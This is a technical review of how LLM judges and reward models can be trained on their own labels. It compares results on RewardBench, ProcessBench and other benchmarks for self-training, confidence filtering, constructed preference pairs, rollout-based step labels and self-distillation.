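EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried a similar idea with two models from early 2024 and found no consistent benefit. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen1.5 0.5B on correct labels, then used its soft labels to train Llama 3 8B. In the next step, which they called strong-to-strong training, the trained Llama model relabelled its own training examples, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of Llama 3 8B on the new labels. They then repeated the relabelling once.

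The tasks were language classification problems, including science questions and ethical judgments, rather than scoring responses. The researchers began with 25 datasets and dropped four on which every model was nearly perfect. On the other 21, they measured how much of the gap between the weak teacher and a Llama model trained on correct labels the student had closed:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

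Each score is an area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If the teacher scores 0.80, the student 0.86 and the ceiling 0.90, the student has recovered 60% of the gap between teacher and ceiling. Llama recovered some of the gap on all 21 datasets when trained on Qwen's labels. Neither round of relabelling consistently improved on that first student.

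The researchers had reason to expect a gain, because the first student is more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Even a perfect copy of it would do no worse, and a fresh student might copy fewer of the weak teacher's mistakes. But they had already stopped the first student's training early to limit that copying. They suggest that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks.

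Their standard loss also included mild self-training with hard labels. Half of each target was the weak teacher's label, and the other half was the student's current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. This loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a test of the average difference gave p = 0.135, so the advantage could be due to chance. Training a model on its own rounded predictions may therefore help a little, at least when an outside label makes up the other half of the target.

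### Which control would settle it

The two results don't really conflict. Yasunaga and colleagues continued training the same judge on new responses, whereas EleutherAI trained a fresh model on examples the first student had already seen. A fresh model doesn't begin with its teacher's predictions, so the zero-gradient argument doesn't apply to it. Yasunaga and colleagues' positive result is more surprising, because the argument does apply to their setup unless rounding or some other step changed the labels.

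The number of datasets tested also matters. If relabelling had no effect, about half of 21 datasets would still show a small gain by chance, and a team that tested on only one benchmark would have an even chance of seeing an improvement.

The gain on RewardBench could have come from new inputs, from rounding or from extra training steps. A few more runs would separate these explanations, each with the same number of training steps and several random seeds:

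| Examples | Labels | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|
| The original 4,000 responses | Human scores | Whether more training was enough |
| The 20,000 new responses | The judge's full distribution | Whether anything changes without rounding |
| The 20,000 new responses | Rounded expected scores | What rounding adds |
| The original 4,000 responses | Rounded expected scores | Whether rounding needs new inputs to help |
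| The 20,000 new responses | The judge's scores, shuffled between responses | Whether the scores matter at all |

The run with the full distribution is the most informative because it uses the same inputs and number of steps as the rounded version but should in theory produce almost no change. If it matched the published gain, rounding could not be the cause, and side effects of training such as weight decay would be the most likely causes.

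### The judge's own reasoning with the original scores

*TRACT*, published in March 2025, also trains a judge on its own output but avoids the circularity by keeping the original scores. Chiang and colleagues used about 100,000 responses with GPT-4's reasoning and its scores from 1 to 5. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with this loss:

L = λ(E − y)² − log p(s, y | x)

Here s is the written reasoning, y is the original score and E is the student's expected score after writing s. The cross-entropy term teaches the student to write the reasoning, and the weight λ was 1. Both terms have to stay in the loss throughout training, because when the researchers trained with cross-entropy first and then with squared error alone, the student often wrote broken or endless reasoning and failed to reach a score.

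Training has two stages:

1. The judge learns from GPT-4's reasoning and scores.
2. It writes new reasoning for every training example. The researchers throw away its scores, attach the original ones, and train a fresh copy of the starting model on the result.

The table shows Mistral-7B's average Pearson correlation over four test sets. "Combined" means the loss above, and a printed score is one sampled from the judge's distribution.

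| Reasoning in training | Loss | Score used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-entropy | Printed | 0.488 |
| None | Squared error | Expected | 0.623 |
| GPT-4's | Cross-entropy | Printed | 0.557 |
| GPT-4's | Combined | Expected | 0.556 |
| The judge's own | Cross-entropy | Printed | 0.521 |
| The judge's own | Cross-entropy | Expected | 0.617 |
| The judge's own | Combined | Expected | 0.650 |
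| The judge's own, continuing from the first-stage model | Combined | Expected | 0.515 |

With the combined loss, replacing GPT-4's reasoning with the judge's own raised the correlation from 0.556 to 0.650. The gain did not come from better reasoning. GPT-4 rated 200 examples of each out of 5 and gave its own reasoning an average of 4.78 and the judge's 4.50.

The gain seems to come from training the judge on the kind of reasoning it uses when scoring. On the training data, the first-stage judge's typical error was 0.12 points when it read GPT-4's reasoning but 0.63 when it read its own. GPT-4's reasoning probably reveals GPT-4's score, so the judge learns to rely on whatever score the reasoning implies. This works badly when the judge has to use its own, less dependable reasoning. The second stage pairs that weaker reasoning with the original score, so the judge can learn how much to rely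 on it. After this stage, its typical error was 0.45 points with either the training reasoning or newly written reasoning.

This also suggests why the second stage needs a fresh model. A judge trained further from the first stage has already learned to rely too heavily on its reasoning, and its correlation fell to 0.515.

Reasoning added less than these comparisons suggest. A judge trained with squared error and no reasoning reached 0.623, only 0.027 below the full method, and the gap with Llama-3.1-8B was 0.033. The full method took about 100 hours of training on one GPU, twice as long as a single stage. As with Yasunaga and colleagues' judge, much of the improvement came from how the researchers read the score. For a judge trained with cross-entropy on its own reasoning, the expected score was 0.096 better than the printed one.

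Because every score in the second stage still came from GPT-4, the method is good evidence for training on self-written reasoning but not for training on self-generated scores.

### Training one pass on the average of several

A judge's own scores can be useful labels if they are better than the score it gives in a single pass. A natural way to get better scores is to average several judgments. Yasunaga and colleagues mention that sampling a score several times is an effective alternative to the expected score, but takes more compute. A developer could do the repeated sampling only while labelling, then train the judge to give the average in a single pass.

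The closest test in 2026 averages over the order of the candidates rather than over sampled reasoning. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) studies models that score several search results or chatbot responses in one prompt. The researchers read each candidate's grade, from 0 to 3, as an expected score without generating any text. Shuffling the candidates changes the grades, so each score is the candidate's average over all orders plus an error that depends on the order.

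The main model, Qwen3-4B, produced its own training labels. For response ranking, the task closest to judging, the researchers trained it on about 30,700 prompts with four responses each. The table gives averages over five test sets. Quality is 1 when the judge always ranks the best response first. The last column shows how often reshuffling the responses changes which ones the judge would supply as the "chosen" and "rejected" examples for training another model.

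| Judge | Orders per training label | Orders when used | Quality | Chosen or rejected response changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 1 | 0.655 | 87.7% |
| Trained on its own single-order scores | 1 | 1 | 0.684 | 86.9% |
| Trained on its own ten-order averages | 10 | 1 | 0.693 | 72.4% |
| Trained with a consistency penalty | 1 | 1 | 0.701 | 66.1% |
| Untrained, averaged when used | None | 10 | 0.716 | 63.6% |

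Training the judge on scores averaged over ten orders gave about 60% of the quality gain from averaging every time the judge is used, with a tenth of the compute at use. Training on scores from a single order gave nearly 50%, so averaging the labels mostly made the judge more stable.

Single-order training resembles the raw case but still produced a gain, probably because the student saw the candidates in a different order from the one the teacher had scored. Its predictions therefore differed from the labels from the start. Training averages over labels, so the student ends up close to the average over orders. This also explains why more averaging did little for quality on search results, which rose from 0.449 with one order per label to 0.455 with ten.

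The gain from single-order labels was also uneven. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 75.4% to 80.6%, but stayed at 59.4% on RewardBench 2 and moved by no more than 0.2 points on two other sets. These figures come from one training run. Averaging the untrained judge over ten orders gave 71.1% on RewardBench 2, so there was considerable room for improvement that training on single-order labels did not achieve.

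The consistency penalty did better with cheaper labels. During training, the judge scores the same candidates in two orders, and the loss for each candidate is

L = (s₁ − y)² + λ · ½[(s₁ − m)² + (s₂ − m)²]

where s₁ and s₂ are its two scores, m is their mean and y is a label from a single order. The second part pulls the two scores together. Without the first part, the judge could satisfy the loss by giving every candidate the same grade. With this loss, accuracy on RewardBench 2 reached 68.3%, most of the way to the ten-order average.

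Frohmann and colleagues also repeated the process, and the second repeat helped less than the first. On search results, a further round of relabelling and training improved Qwen3-4B's quality by 0.007, and the round after that by 0.001. A small Gemma model gained 0.014 and then 0.004. Once the judge has learned the average, it has little else to learn from its own scores.

An earlier experiment compressed a longer judging procedure into one pass. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, had Llama-2-70B-chat list criteria for a prompt, score the responses on each criterion separately and average the results. They then trained the same model to give the final verdict directly. On 273 pairs of chatbot responses, the results were:

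| Judge | Agreement with humans | Verdict changes when the responses swap places | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 32.0% | 56.7% | 4 |
| Criteria, then average | 49.1% | 30.4% | 2,118 |
| Direct verdict after training | 58.4% | 12.2% | 4 |

The trained judge beat the procedure that had produced its labels. But the researchers had dropped every pair on which swapping the responses changed the verdict, and they didn't train a judge without this filter. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to averaging alone. They compared filtered and unfiltered training on a simple word puzzle, joining the last letters of two words. Training on unfiltered answers from a two-step method raised direct accuracy from 30.0% to 87.5%, and filtering the answers raised it to 98.0%.

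The same approach failed on school mathematics. Yu and colleagues labelled each problem with the majority answer from ten worked solutions, and 56.8% of the labels were correct. They then trained the model to state the answer without intermediate steps. It got 7.1% of new problems right, slightly less than the 7.6% it got before training when shown eight example answers. The labels were far more accurate than the model's direct answers, but the model could not do the calculation in one step. A judge that has to check a long proof or program would probably have the same problem, however many of its own verdicts went into each label.

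## Judges retrained on their own judgments after filtering

A judge can become more accurate by training on its own verdicts if a filter removes wrong verdicts more often than right ones. The simplest filter uses the judge's own confidence and needs no outside information. Researchers can also build examples whose right verdict they know in advance, then keep only the judgments that reach it.

### Keeping the verdicts the judge is sure of

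He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, pooled eight public datasets with about 700,000 response pairs, kept the labels on a small share and hid the rest. Their two main models are pairwise judges that write no reasoning. The procedure is:

1. Fine-tune a chat model on the labelled pairs.
2. Have it judge every unlabelled pair, and treat each verdict as a hard pseudo-label.
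3. Keep the pseudo-labels to which it gave a probability of at least 0.8.
4. Fine-tune the original chat model on the labelled pairs plus the kept pseudo-labels, then repeat from step 2 with the new judge.

He and colleagues ran three rounds. Llama3-8B began with 43,750 labelled pairs and Gemma-2B with 175,000. The table gives RewardBench scores in percent, and the second column shows how many of the unlabelled pairs passed the filter:

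| Judge | Unlabelled pairs kept | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, labelled pairs only | None | 96.1 | 40.8 | 62.4 | 76.1 | 68.8 |
| Llama3-8B, round 1 | 8% | 97.8 | 52.9 | 74.0 | 91.3 | 79.0 |
| Llama3-8B, round 2 | 38% | 96.7 | 64.0 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 82.8 |
| Llama3-8B, round 3 | 47% | 98.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 93.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama3-8B, all real labels | Not used | 98.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 92.1 | 86.2 |
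| Gemma-2B, labelled pairs only | None | 90.8 | 36.0 | 31.4 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Gemma-2B, round 1 | 26% | 95.3 | 37.1 | 47.7 | 41.4 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-2B, round 2 | 44% | 94.4 | 37.1 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B, round 3 | 43% | 94.4 | 35.7 | 53.8 | 66.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-2B, all real labels | Not used | 95.0 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 68.8 | 65.8 |

Self-training closed 88% of the score gap between training on few labels and training on all labels for Llama, and 76% for Gemma. Llama trained on 175,000 real labels without self-training scored 83.7, so three rounds of self-training raised the score about as much as quadrupling the number of real labels.

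It is less clear how much of the gain came from the threshold. He et al. argue that training on every pseudo-label would leave the judge no better than before, but they did not test this. Each round also started from a fresh copy of the chat model and included the real labels again, and either of these could have produced some of the gain without any filter.

Gemma gained 6.9 points in the second round and only 0.3 in the third. A likely reason is that the pseudo-labels had stopped changing. Gemma kept about 231,000 of them in the second round and 228,000 in the third, and a judge that retrains on nearly the same labels will change little. He et al. suggest that the model had reached the limit of what it could learn, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same model scored 3.2 points higher when it trained on all the real labels.

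Fine-tuning on real labels lowered Gemma's Chat Hard score from the untrained chat model's 50.0 to 36.0, before any self-training. Even with all the real labels, Gemma reached only 37.5. He and colleagues attribute this to length, because the better answer tends to be longer in Chat and shorter in Chat Hard, and a small model struggles to learn both patterns. Llama's score also fell, from 53.3 to 40.8, but then recovered.

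A third model, PairRM, gives better evidence that training on self-generated labels can cause harm. This existing reward model with 0.4 billion parameters was trained further only on its own confident pseudo-labels, so new outside labels can't explain why its Chat Hard score fell from 53.3 to 43.0. Its average score still rose from 58.0 to 70.1, almost entirely because its Safety score rose from 39.8 to 88.9.

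### Why confident errors pass the filter

A confidence threshold removes the pairs on which the judge hesitates. If the judge has a systematic bias, it may not hesitate at all.

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs of answers, 100 of which compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one. On the other 900, the judge is confident about 500 and right on 480 of those. On the 100 short-long pairs, it confidently picks the long answer 80 times. The filter keeps these 580 confident labels, and 83% of them are correct, which is about the accuracy expected from a threshold of 0.8. But all 80 labels it keeps for the short-long pairs are wrong, and these pairs now make up 14% of the training data, up from 10% of the original pairs.

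He and colleagues found that Gemma's calibration, or how well its stated probabilities match its actual accuracy, improved over the three rounds. Such an average would not reveal the problem in the example, because the judge's good results on ordinary pairs hide its errors on the others. Raising the threshold wouldn't help either if the judge is most confident where it is biased. To find such errors, a developer needs clean labels for each kind of pair that might trigger a bias.

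### Building pairs with a known winner

The Self-Taught Evaluator (Section 1) uses training pairs in which the intended loser is a good answer to a slightly different request, rather than relying on confidence. Wang and colleagues started from 20,582 real user requests that a language model had classed as reasoning tasks, and Mixtral 8x22B wrote both answers. Asking a model directly for a bad answer gave a lower RewardBench score after one round, 80.7 instead of 83.8.

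After keeping one judgment per pair that picked the intended winner, out of 15 attempts, the researchers balanced the data so that the first and second answers won equally often, and fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the starting or "seed" model, afresh in each round:

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
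| Round 1 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 83.9 |
| Round 2 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 | 86.0 |
| Round 3 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 87.5 |
| Round 4 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 87.7 |
| Round 5 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 88.3 |

Mixtral also wrote the judgments for the first round, which produced the largest gain, so that gain did not come purely from self-training. When Llama wrote both the answers and the judgments, the first round reached 81.4, still six points above the seed model. Llama wrote its own judgments in all later rounds.

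For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran the same procedure on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 pairs with human labels. The judge trained on human labels scored higher than the one trained on constructed pairs after one round (85.6), but reached only 87.0 after four. Training on the constructed pairs therefore compared well with training on a modest human dataset, at least on RewardBench.

The gains were smaller on other tests. Agreement with human votes on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. Accuracy on HelpSteer2's validation pairs rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, and consistent accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%. The judge may have gained more on RewardBench partly because Wang and colleagues' training pairs resemble many of the pairs in its Chat Hard category, where the judge improved most. About half of the Chat Hard pairs come from tests in which, as in the training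 pairs, the worse answer responds to a similar but different instruction.

Some position bias also remained. The final judge scored 91.1 on RewardBench when the better response always came second, and 85.5 when it always came first.

### The same idea with images

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. The judge, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, also wrote all the answers it trained on, so no other model was involved.

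They built pairs in two ways. For image descriptions and other long answers, the model wrote an answer and then a version with deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong colour or number of objects. For questions with short answers, it answered 16 times. If at least five attempts agreed on the most common answer, that answer became the intended winner and a different one became the loser.

The filter was stricter than Wang and colleagues', because the judge had to pick the intended winner in both orders. It kept 19% of the data at the start and 43% by the fourth round. The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench and, in the last three columns, on Multimodal RewardBench (MMRB):

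| Judge | VL-RewardBench average | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | MMRB average | MMRB Safety | MMRB visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.383 | 0.297 | 0.304 | 0.549 | 0.499 | 0.317 | 0.565 |
| Round 1 | 0.452 | 0.398 | 0.362 | 0.596 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.651 |
| Round 2 | 0.521 | 0.453 | 0.529 | 0.580 | 0.521 | 0.304 | 0.693 |
| Round 3 | 0.488 | 0.425 | 0.426 | 0.612 | 0.538 | 0.307 | 0.701 |
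| Round 4 | 0.538 | 0.503 | 0.514 | 0.596 | 0.539 | 0.329 | 0.689 |

The judge's final VL-RewardBench average is 0.51 in the paper's abstract but 0.538 in its results table. The lower figure is close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.536 and the higher one matches it, but GPT-4o scored well above both at 0.624. Both benchmarks ask which of two answers is better, so guessing would score about 0.5, and much of the judge's improvement was from below that level to slightly above it.

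The gains reflect what the training pairs contained. The Hallucination score rose a great deal, and the deliberate mistakes in the image descriptions are a kind of hallucination. The Safety score hardly moved, and Lin and colleagues point out that none of their pairs contained harmful content. In round 3, the Hallucination score fell 10 points before regaining most of them, which suggests that results from single rounds are noisy. The researchers also used the two benchmarks to decide when to stop training, so the final scores are a little higher than they would be on data not used for that decision.

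### How often the intended winner is the wrong one

Neither team measured how many of its constructed labels were wrong, although the method depends on them. A "slightly different" request can have the same answer as the original. Wang and colleagues print an example in which the user asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both responses calculate 35% the same way. The judgment ranks the first higher because it uses the term "percentage difference", though the second response's term, "percentage increase", describes the calculation better. Training on this teaches the judge to invent a reason for preferring one of two equally good answers.

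Image descriptions carry a similar risk. If the original description gives the wrong number of people, changing that number to another wrong one doesn't make the description worse.

A filter can catch some of these errors, but taking the best of 15 judgments catches very few. Suppose that 10% of the constructed labels are wrong and that the judge picks the truly better answer 70% of the time, independently on each attempt:

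| Attempts per pair | Correctly labelled pairs kept | Wrongly labelled pairs kept | Share of kept labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 4.5% |
| 15 | Almost 100% | 99.5% | 10% |

With 15 attempts, the judge almost always reaches the intended verdict at least once, whether or not that verdict is right. Real judges tend to repeat the same verdict across attempts, so more of the wrongly labelled pairs would drop out than the table shows. Still, the sampling mostly finds written reasoning that ends in the intended verdict and does little to check whether that verdict is right.

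An experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that a moderate error rate may be tolerable. For questions with short answers, they compared training pairs built from the model's most common answer with pairs built from the dataset's correct answer. Although the most common answer is sometimes wrong, judges trained on those pairs were better by a relative 8.6% on reasoning and 9.5% on visual questions. Part of the advantage arose because more of those pairs passed the filter, but some of it remained when both sets had the same amount of data.

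They suspect that a correct verdict often comes with bad reasoning. In one of their examples, the judge picked the right answer for its style and overlooked a transcription error in one of the responses. Another possibility is that requiring five matching answers selects questions the model understands, and that its reasoning on those is more useful for training.

Experts could measure the error rate with little effort. If they checked 200 constructed pairs and found 10% of the labels wrong, the true rate would probably be within about four percentage points of that.

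### Labels for single steps of a solution

A process reward model is a judge that scores every step of a written solution. Many mathematics problems have a known final answer but no labels for the steps towards it, and paying people to label the steps is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels them automatically. A language model continues the solution several times from a given step (each continuation is called a rollout). The hard label marks the step as correct if any rollout reaches the known final answer. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach it.

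This measures whether the model can still reach the answer, which isn't the same as whether the step is right. A capable model may notice an earlier mistake and repair it, so a wrong step gets a good label. On a difficult problem, the model may fail after a perfectly good step. If a model repairs a given mistake in a fraction r of its rollouts, the chance that the wrong step passes as correct after N rollouts is

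1 − (1 − r)^N

With r = 0.1, this is 34% for four rollouts and 57% for eight. More rollouts also make a correct step less likely to fail. If the model solves the problem from that step 20% of the time, the step is mislabeled 41% of the time with four rollouts and 17% with eight. The best number of rollouts therefore depends on how hard the problem is and how good the model is.

The Math-Shepherd team checked by hand 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The hard labels were right 86% of the time with four rollouts and less often with more. The team said the effect of this noise on the trained model was still undetermined.

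Later work found a large effect. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested models on ProcessBench, where a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or state that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. A model trained on the Math-Shepherd data scored 28.9, while one trained on fewer solutions with human labels scored 56.5.

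Yet when Zhang and colleagues used such models to pick the best of eight solutions, the ranking reversed. A model trained on the researchers' own rollout labels picked a solution with a correct final answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. This test had hidden the problem because scoring the picks by their final answers favors models that predict success, which is what rollout labels measure.

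*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels with human labels to see where the rollout labels go wrong. The labelling model tended to place the first mistake too early on problems it could rarely solve. A strong model placed it too late mainly on problems it found easy, because it could repair the mistake. These errors are systematic, since they depend on the problem's difficulty and on the labelling model.

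### Filtering the step labels

The three most recent approaches filter rollout labels in different ways:

- Zhang and colleagues had a much larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, check the same solutions. They kept a solution only if the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the first mistake was.
- Ding and colleagues used no larger judge. They kept problems that the labelling model could usually solve, and softened the labels on steps just before the apparent mistake. They also divided each soft label by the model's success rate on the whole problem, up to a maximum of 1. If the model solves a problem half the time from scratch and 40% of the time from a given step, the label for that step becomes 0.8.
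- Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, had a 7-billion-parameter judge look for rollouts that had repaired the step in question, and counted those as failures. The model they trained on the corrected labels then revised them over three rounds. Wherever its prediction differed from a label by more than a set amount, the prediction replaced the label.

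All the models in the table below started from versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Study | Step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Rollouts, unfiltered | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 72B judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human | 264,000 | 56.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rollouts and 72B judge agree | 1.5 million | 73.5 |
| Ding and colleagues | Rollouts from a 1.5B model, filtered | 101,000 | 56.8 |
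| Ding and colleagues | Rollouts from three models, filtered | 197,000 | 59.1 |
| Xie and colleagues | Rollouts, unfiltered | 128,000 | 30.4 |
| Xie and colleagues | Repaired steps corrected | 128,000 | 44.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | Then revised by the trained model | 128,000 | 57.4 |

Requiring agreement works because rollouts and a judge make mistakes for different reasons. If one source is right on 65% of yes-or-no labels and the other on 75%, with independent errors, they agree on 57.5% of the labels, and 85% of those are right. In the experiment with 860,000 solutions, Zhang and colleagues' filter removed about 60% of the data. The model trained on the rest was clearly better than the one trained on all the rollout labels and about as good as the one trained on all the judge's labels.

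For the final model, the researchers began with 3 million solutions and kept half. The model scored 73.5, beating the larger 72B judge that had helped filter its labels, which scored 61.2 when prompted to do the same task. But a model trained on the smaller dataset with the same filter scored only about 46, so much of the difference must come from the extra data or other changes to the training.

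Hard and soft labels gave similar results on Zhang and colleagues' unfiltered data, but hard labels were much better after filtering. A correct step in a difficult problem gets a low soft label because few rollouts succeed, even though those failures come from the model's later steps.

Xie and colleagues' results show that the overall error rate of the labels is a poor guide to how well a model trained on them will perform. Before correction, the rollout labels matched human labels on 61 to 67% of steps, depending on the model that produced the rollouts. For the model used to label the training data, the judge's corrections raised agreement only from 66.5% to 69.3%, but the trained model's F1 rose by 14 points. The corrections targeted wrong steps that had been labeled as good, which had taught the trained model to miss mistakes. Its accuracy on flawed solutions to competition problems rose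 from 21.5% to 41.9%.

Letting the model revise its own labels added a further 13 points, a gain that is harder to explain because the model received no new information. Like Zhao's relabelling, the method works if the remaining errors are scattered, but it can't correct a mistake that the model has learned to make. The gains got smaller in later rounds, as they did for He and colleagues' Llama judge.

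Ding and colleagues' headline result is a rise from 19.9, the score of a chat model that was only prompted, to 59.1. A fairer comparison is with human labels, which their 101,000 filtered solutions roughly matched. They estimate that the filtered labels took 6% of the computation that ordinary rollout labelling needs.

The two models have equal F1 scores but make different errors. On Olympiad problems, the model trained on human labels classified 87.3% of correct solutions as free of mistakes, compared with 45.4% for Ding and colleagues' smaller-data model. The smaller-data model made up for this by finding more of the real mistakes. Ding and colleagues' filter discards problems that the labelling model usually fails to solve, so the training data contains few correct solutions to hard problems. This may be why the model so often marks such solutions as wrong.

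## Judges taught by a copy of themselves that sees more

Filtering improves a judge's training labels by discarding some of them. A self-teacher can instead produce better labels to begin with, because it is a copy of the judge that sees information the student doesn't, such as a correct answer.

### How the same model can teach itself

Let x be the question and the response under review, and c the extra information. One set of weights gives two distributions over the scores k: q(k) = p(k | x, c) for the self-teacher and p(k) = p(k | x) for the student. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are:

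KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(k) log [q(k) / p(k)]

Each training step holds q fixed. In raw self-scoring, as in ALMA, q equals p at the start, so there is nothing to learn, but here c makes them differ. Suppose a response states that 17 × 24 = 418. Without seeing the correct product, 408, the judge gives a score of 8 a probability of 0.6 and a score of 2 a probability of 0.1. When it sees the correct product, those probabilities become 0.05 and 0.8. Training therefore makes the 8 less likely and the 2 more likely.

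If the judge writes out its reasoning, the same comparison applies to every token. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) describes the usual procedure, applied to mathematics. The student writes an attempt, the model predicts each token of that attempt with and without the reference solution, and the loss compares the two predictions. The self-teacher, which is the model with the solution, generates no text. Because the student trains on its own text, it avoids the problem of TRACT's first-stage judge, which learned from GPT-4's reasoning but had to score from its own.

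The student never sees c, so the best it can do is to average the self-teacher's distributions over every c that could accompany the same x:

p(k | x) = Σ P(c | x) · p(k | x, c), summed over c

The student could learn to check a multiplication, which has only one correct product. When a response gives an obscure historical date, the student may learn only that responses of this kind are often wrong.

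The formula also shows why c usually has to come from outside the judge. If the judge generated c itself and its probabilities were perfectly consistent, the average would equal its original distribution, and training would not change it. Training can improve the judge only if c adds outside information or the judge fails to use information it already has.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) studies judges that gave different verdicts on a criterion when they graded several at once than when they graded it alone. It trains the judges to bring their joint verdicts closer to their separate ones. The self-teacher therefore sees less than the student, with one criterion at a time and no outside labels. Training made the judges much more consistent, but not clearly more accurate. On a set of scientific answers, it raised the agreement between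 Qwen3-8B's joint and separate verdicts from 77.4% to 91.4%. On medical conversations, agreement between the joint verdicts and GPT-4.1 fell by 4.2 points for that model and rose by 0.4 to 2.9 points for three others.

Outside information helps a judge only if it suits the task. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference answer raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on good and bad answers) from 0.645 to 0.919 on one dataset. On a set of summaries, balanced accuracy was 0.565 with no extra information, 0.552 with a reference summary and 0.769 with the original article. A good summary can differ a lot from the reference, so a mismatch is weak evidence that the summary is inaccurate.

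### Reference answers from GPT-4

Ye and Ng (2024), in *Self-Judge*, built a judge called Self-J around reference answers. They worked with five chat models, all based on Llama 2 or similar models from 2023, and trained a separate judge for each:

1. The chat model answers 30,000 instructions, for which GPT-4 has also written reference answers.
2. The chat model rates its own answers from 1 to 10 with the references in view.
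3. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors, measures how similar each answer is to its reference. The label is a weighted average of this similarity and the self-rating, with the weight chosen on 150 examples that GPT-4 had scored.
4. The researchers adjust the labels so that all ten scores are equally common, and fine-tune Llama-2-13B on them.

For a label z, the loss has three parts:

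L = −log p(z | x, c) − β log p(z | x) + γ KL[p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x, c)]

The first part trains the self-teacher to predict the label with the reference, and the second trains the student to predict the label without it. The third trains the student to match the self-teacher's whole distribution. Ye and Ng set β to 2 and γ to 0.3, and used the expected score at test time.

The table gives Pearson correlations with GPT-4's scores on 850 test instructions, averaged over the five chat models:

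| Judge | Sees the reference at test time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, untrained as a judge | No | 0.115 |
| Chat model, untrained as a judge | Yes | 0.479 |
| Self-rating blended with similarity | Yes | 0.600 |
| Trained on the blended labels only | No | 0.546 |
| Self-J, all three parts of the loss | No | 0.587 |
| Self-J, all three parts of the loss | Yes | 0.703 |
| Auto-J, trained on GPT-4's judgments | No | 0.435 |
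| UltraRM, trained on GPT-4's preferences | No | 0.530 |

References made the untrained models far better judges, and most of that benefit reached the student through ordinary training on the blended labels. The self-teacher added another 0.041. It helped with all five chat models, by 0.017 to 0.066, so the gain is probably real. But the run without self-distillation dropped both the first and third parts of the loss, so it is unclear whether the student gained from matching the self-teacher's distribution or from practising with references.

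Self-J also beat both judges trained on GPT-4's labels, though UltraRM was slightly ahead on answers from Llama-2-70B-chat. Self-J had an advantage in this comparison, because each of its judges was trained on answers from the same chat model it was tested on, and the training and test instructions came from the same collection.

Self-J is independent of GPT-4, as Ye and Ng describe it, only in the sense that GPT-4 did not score the 30,000 training answers. GPT-4 wrote all the references and supplied the test scores by comparing each answer with one of its own. A judge that had learned only how closely an answer resembles GPT-4's would do well on this test, and no human scores were available to check for that. The method also saves little money, since writing 30,000 answers normally costs more than scoring 30,000. The paper lacks a comparison with Llama-2-13B trained on GPT-4's scores for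 the same answers. Self-J makes more sense where good references already exist, as with exam questions that have model answers.

The higher correlation also didn't help the judge choose between answers to the same question. When the judges picked the best of 32 answers from WizardLM-13B, Self-J's picks won 15.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval benchmark, up from 12.0% without selection. Picks by a simpler judge, trained only on the self-ratings made with references, won 17.2%.

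### An annotator's reasons

A reference answer doesn't help much with a question of taste, such as which of two stories is better. For such questions, the useful information is which criterion should decide. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, took this information from HelpSteer3-Preference, where human annotators explained each preference in a sentence or two. The student reads a pair of responses and writes a judgment. The self-teacher reads the same judgment with the annotator's explanation in its prompt.

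The usual alternative, reinforcement learning on the final verdict, rewards a judgment if its verdict matches the label. Every token gets the same credit, so a judge that picked the wrong criterion gets no direct sign of where it went wrong. The self-teacher's signal is more specific. In a sample of 102 judgments, the passages that named and defined criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the loss.

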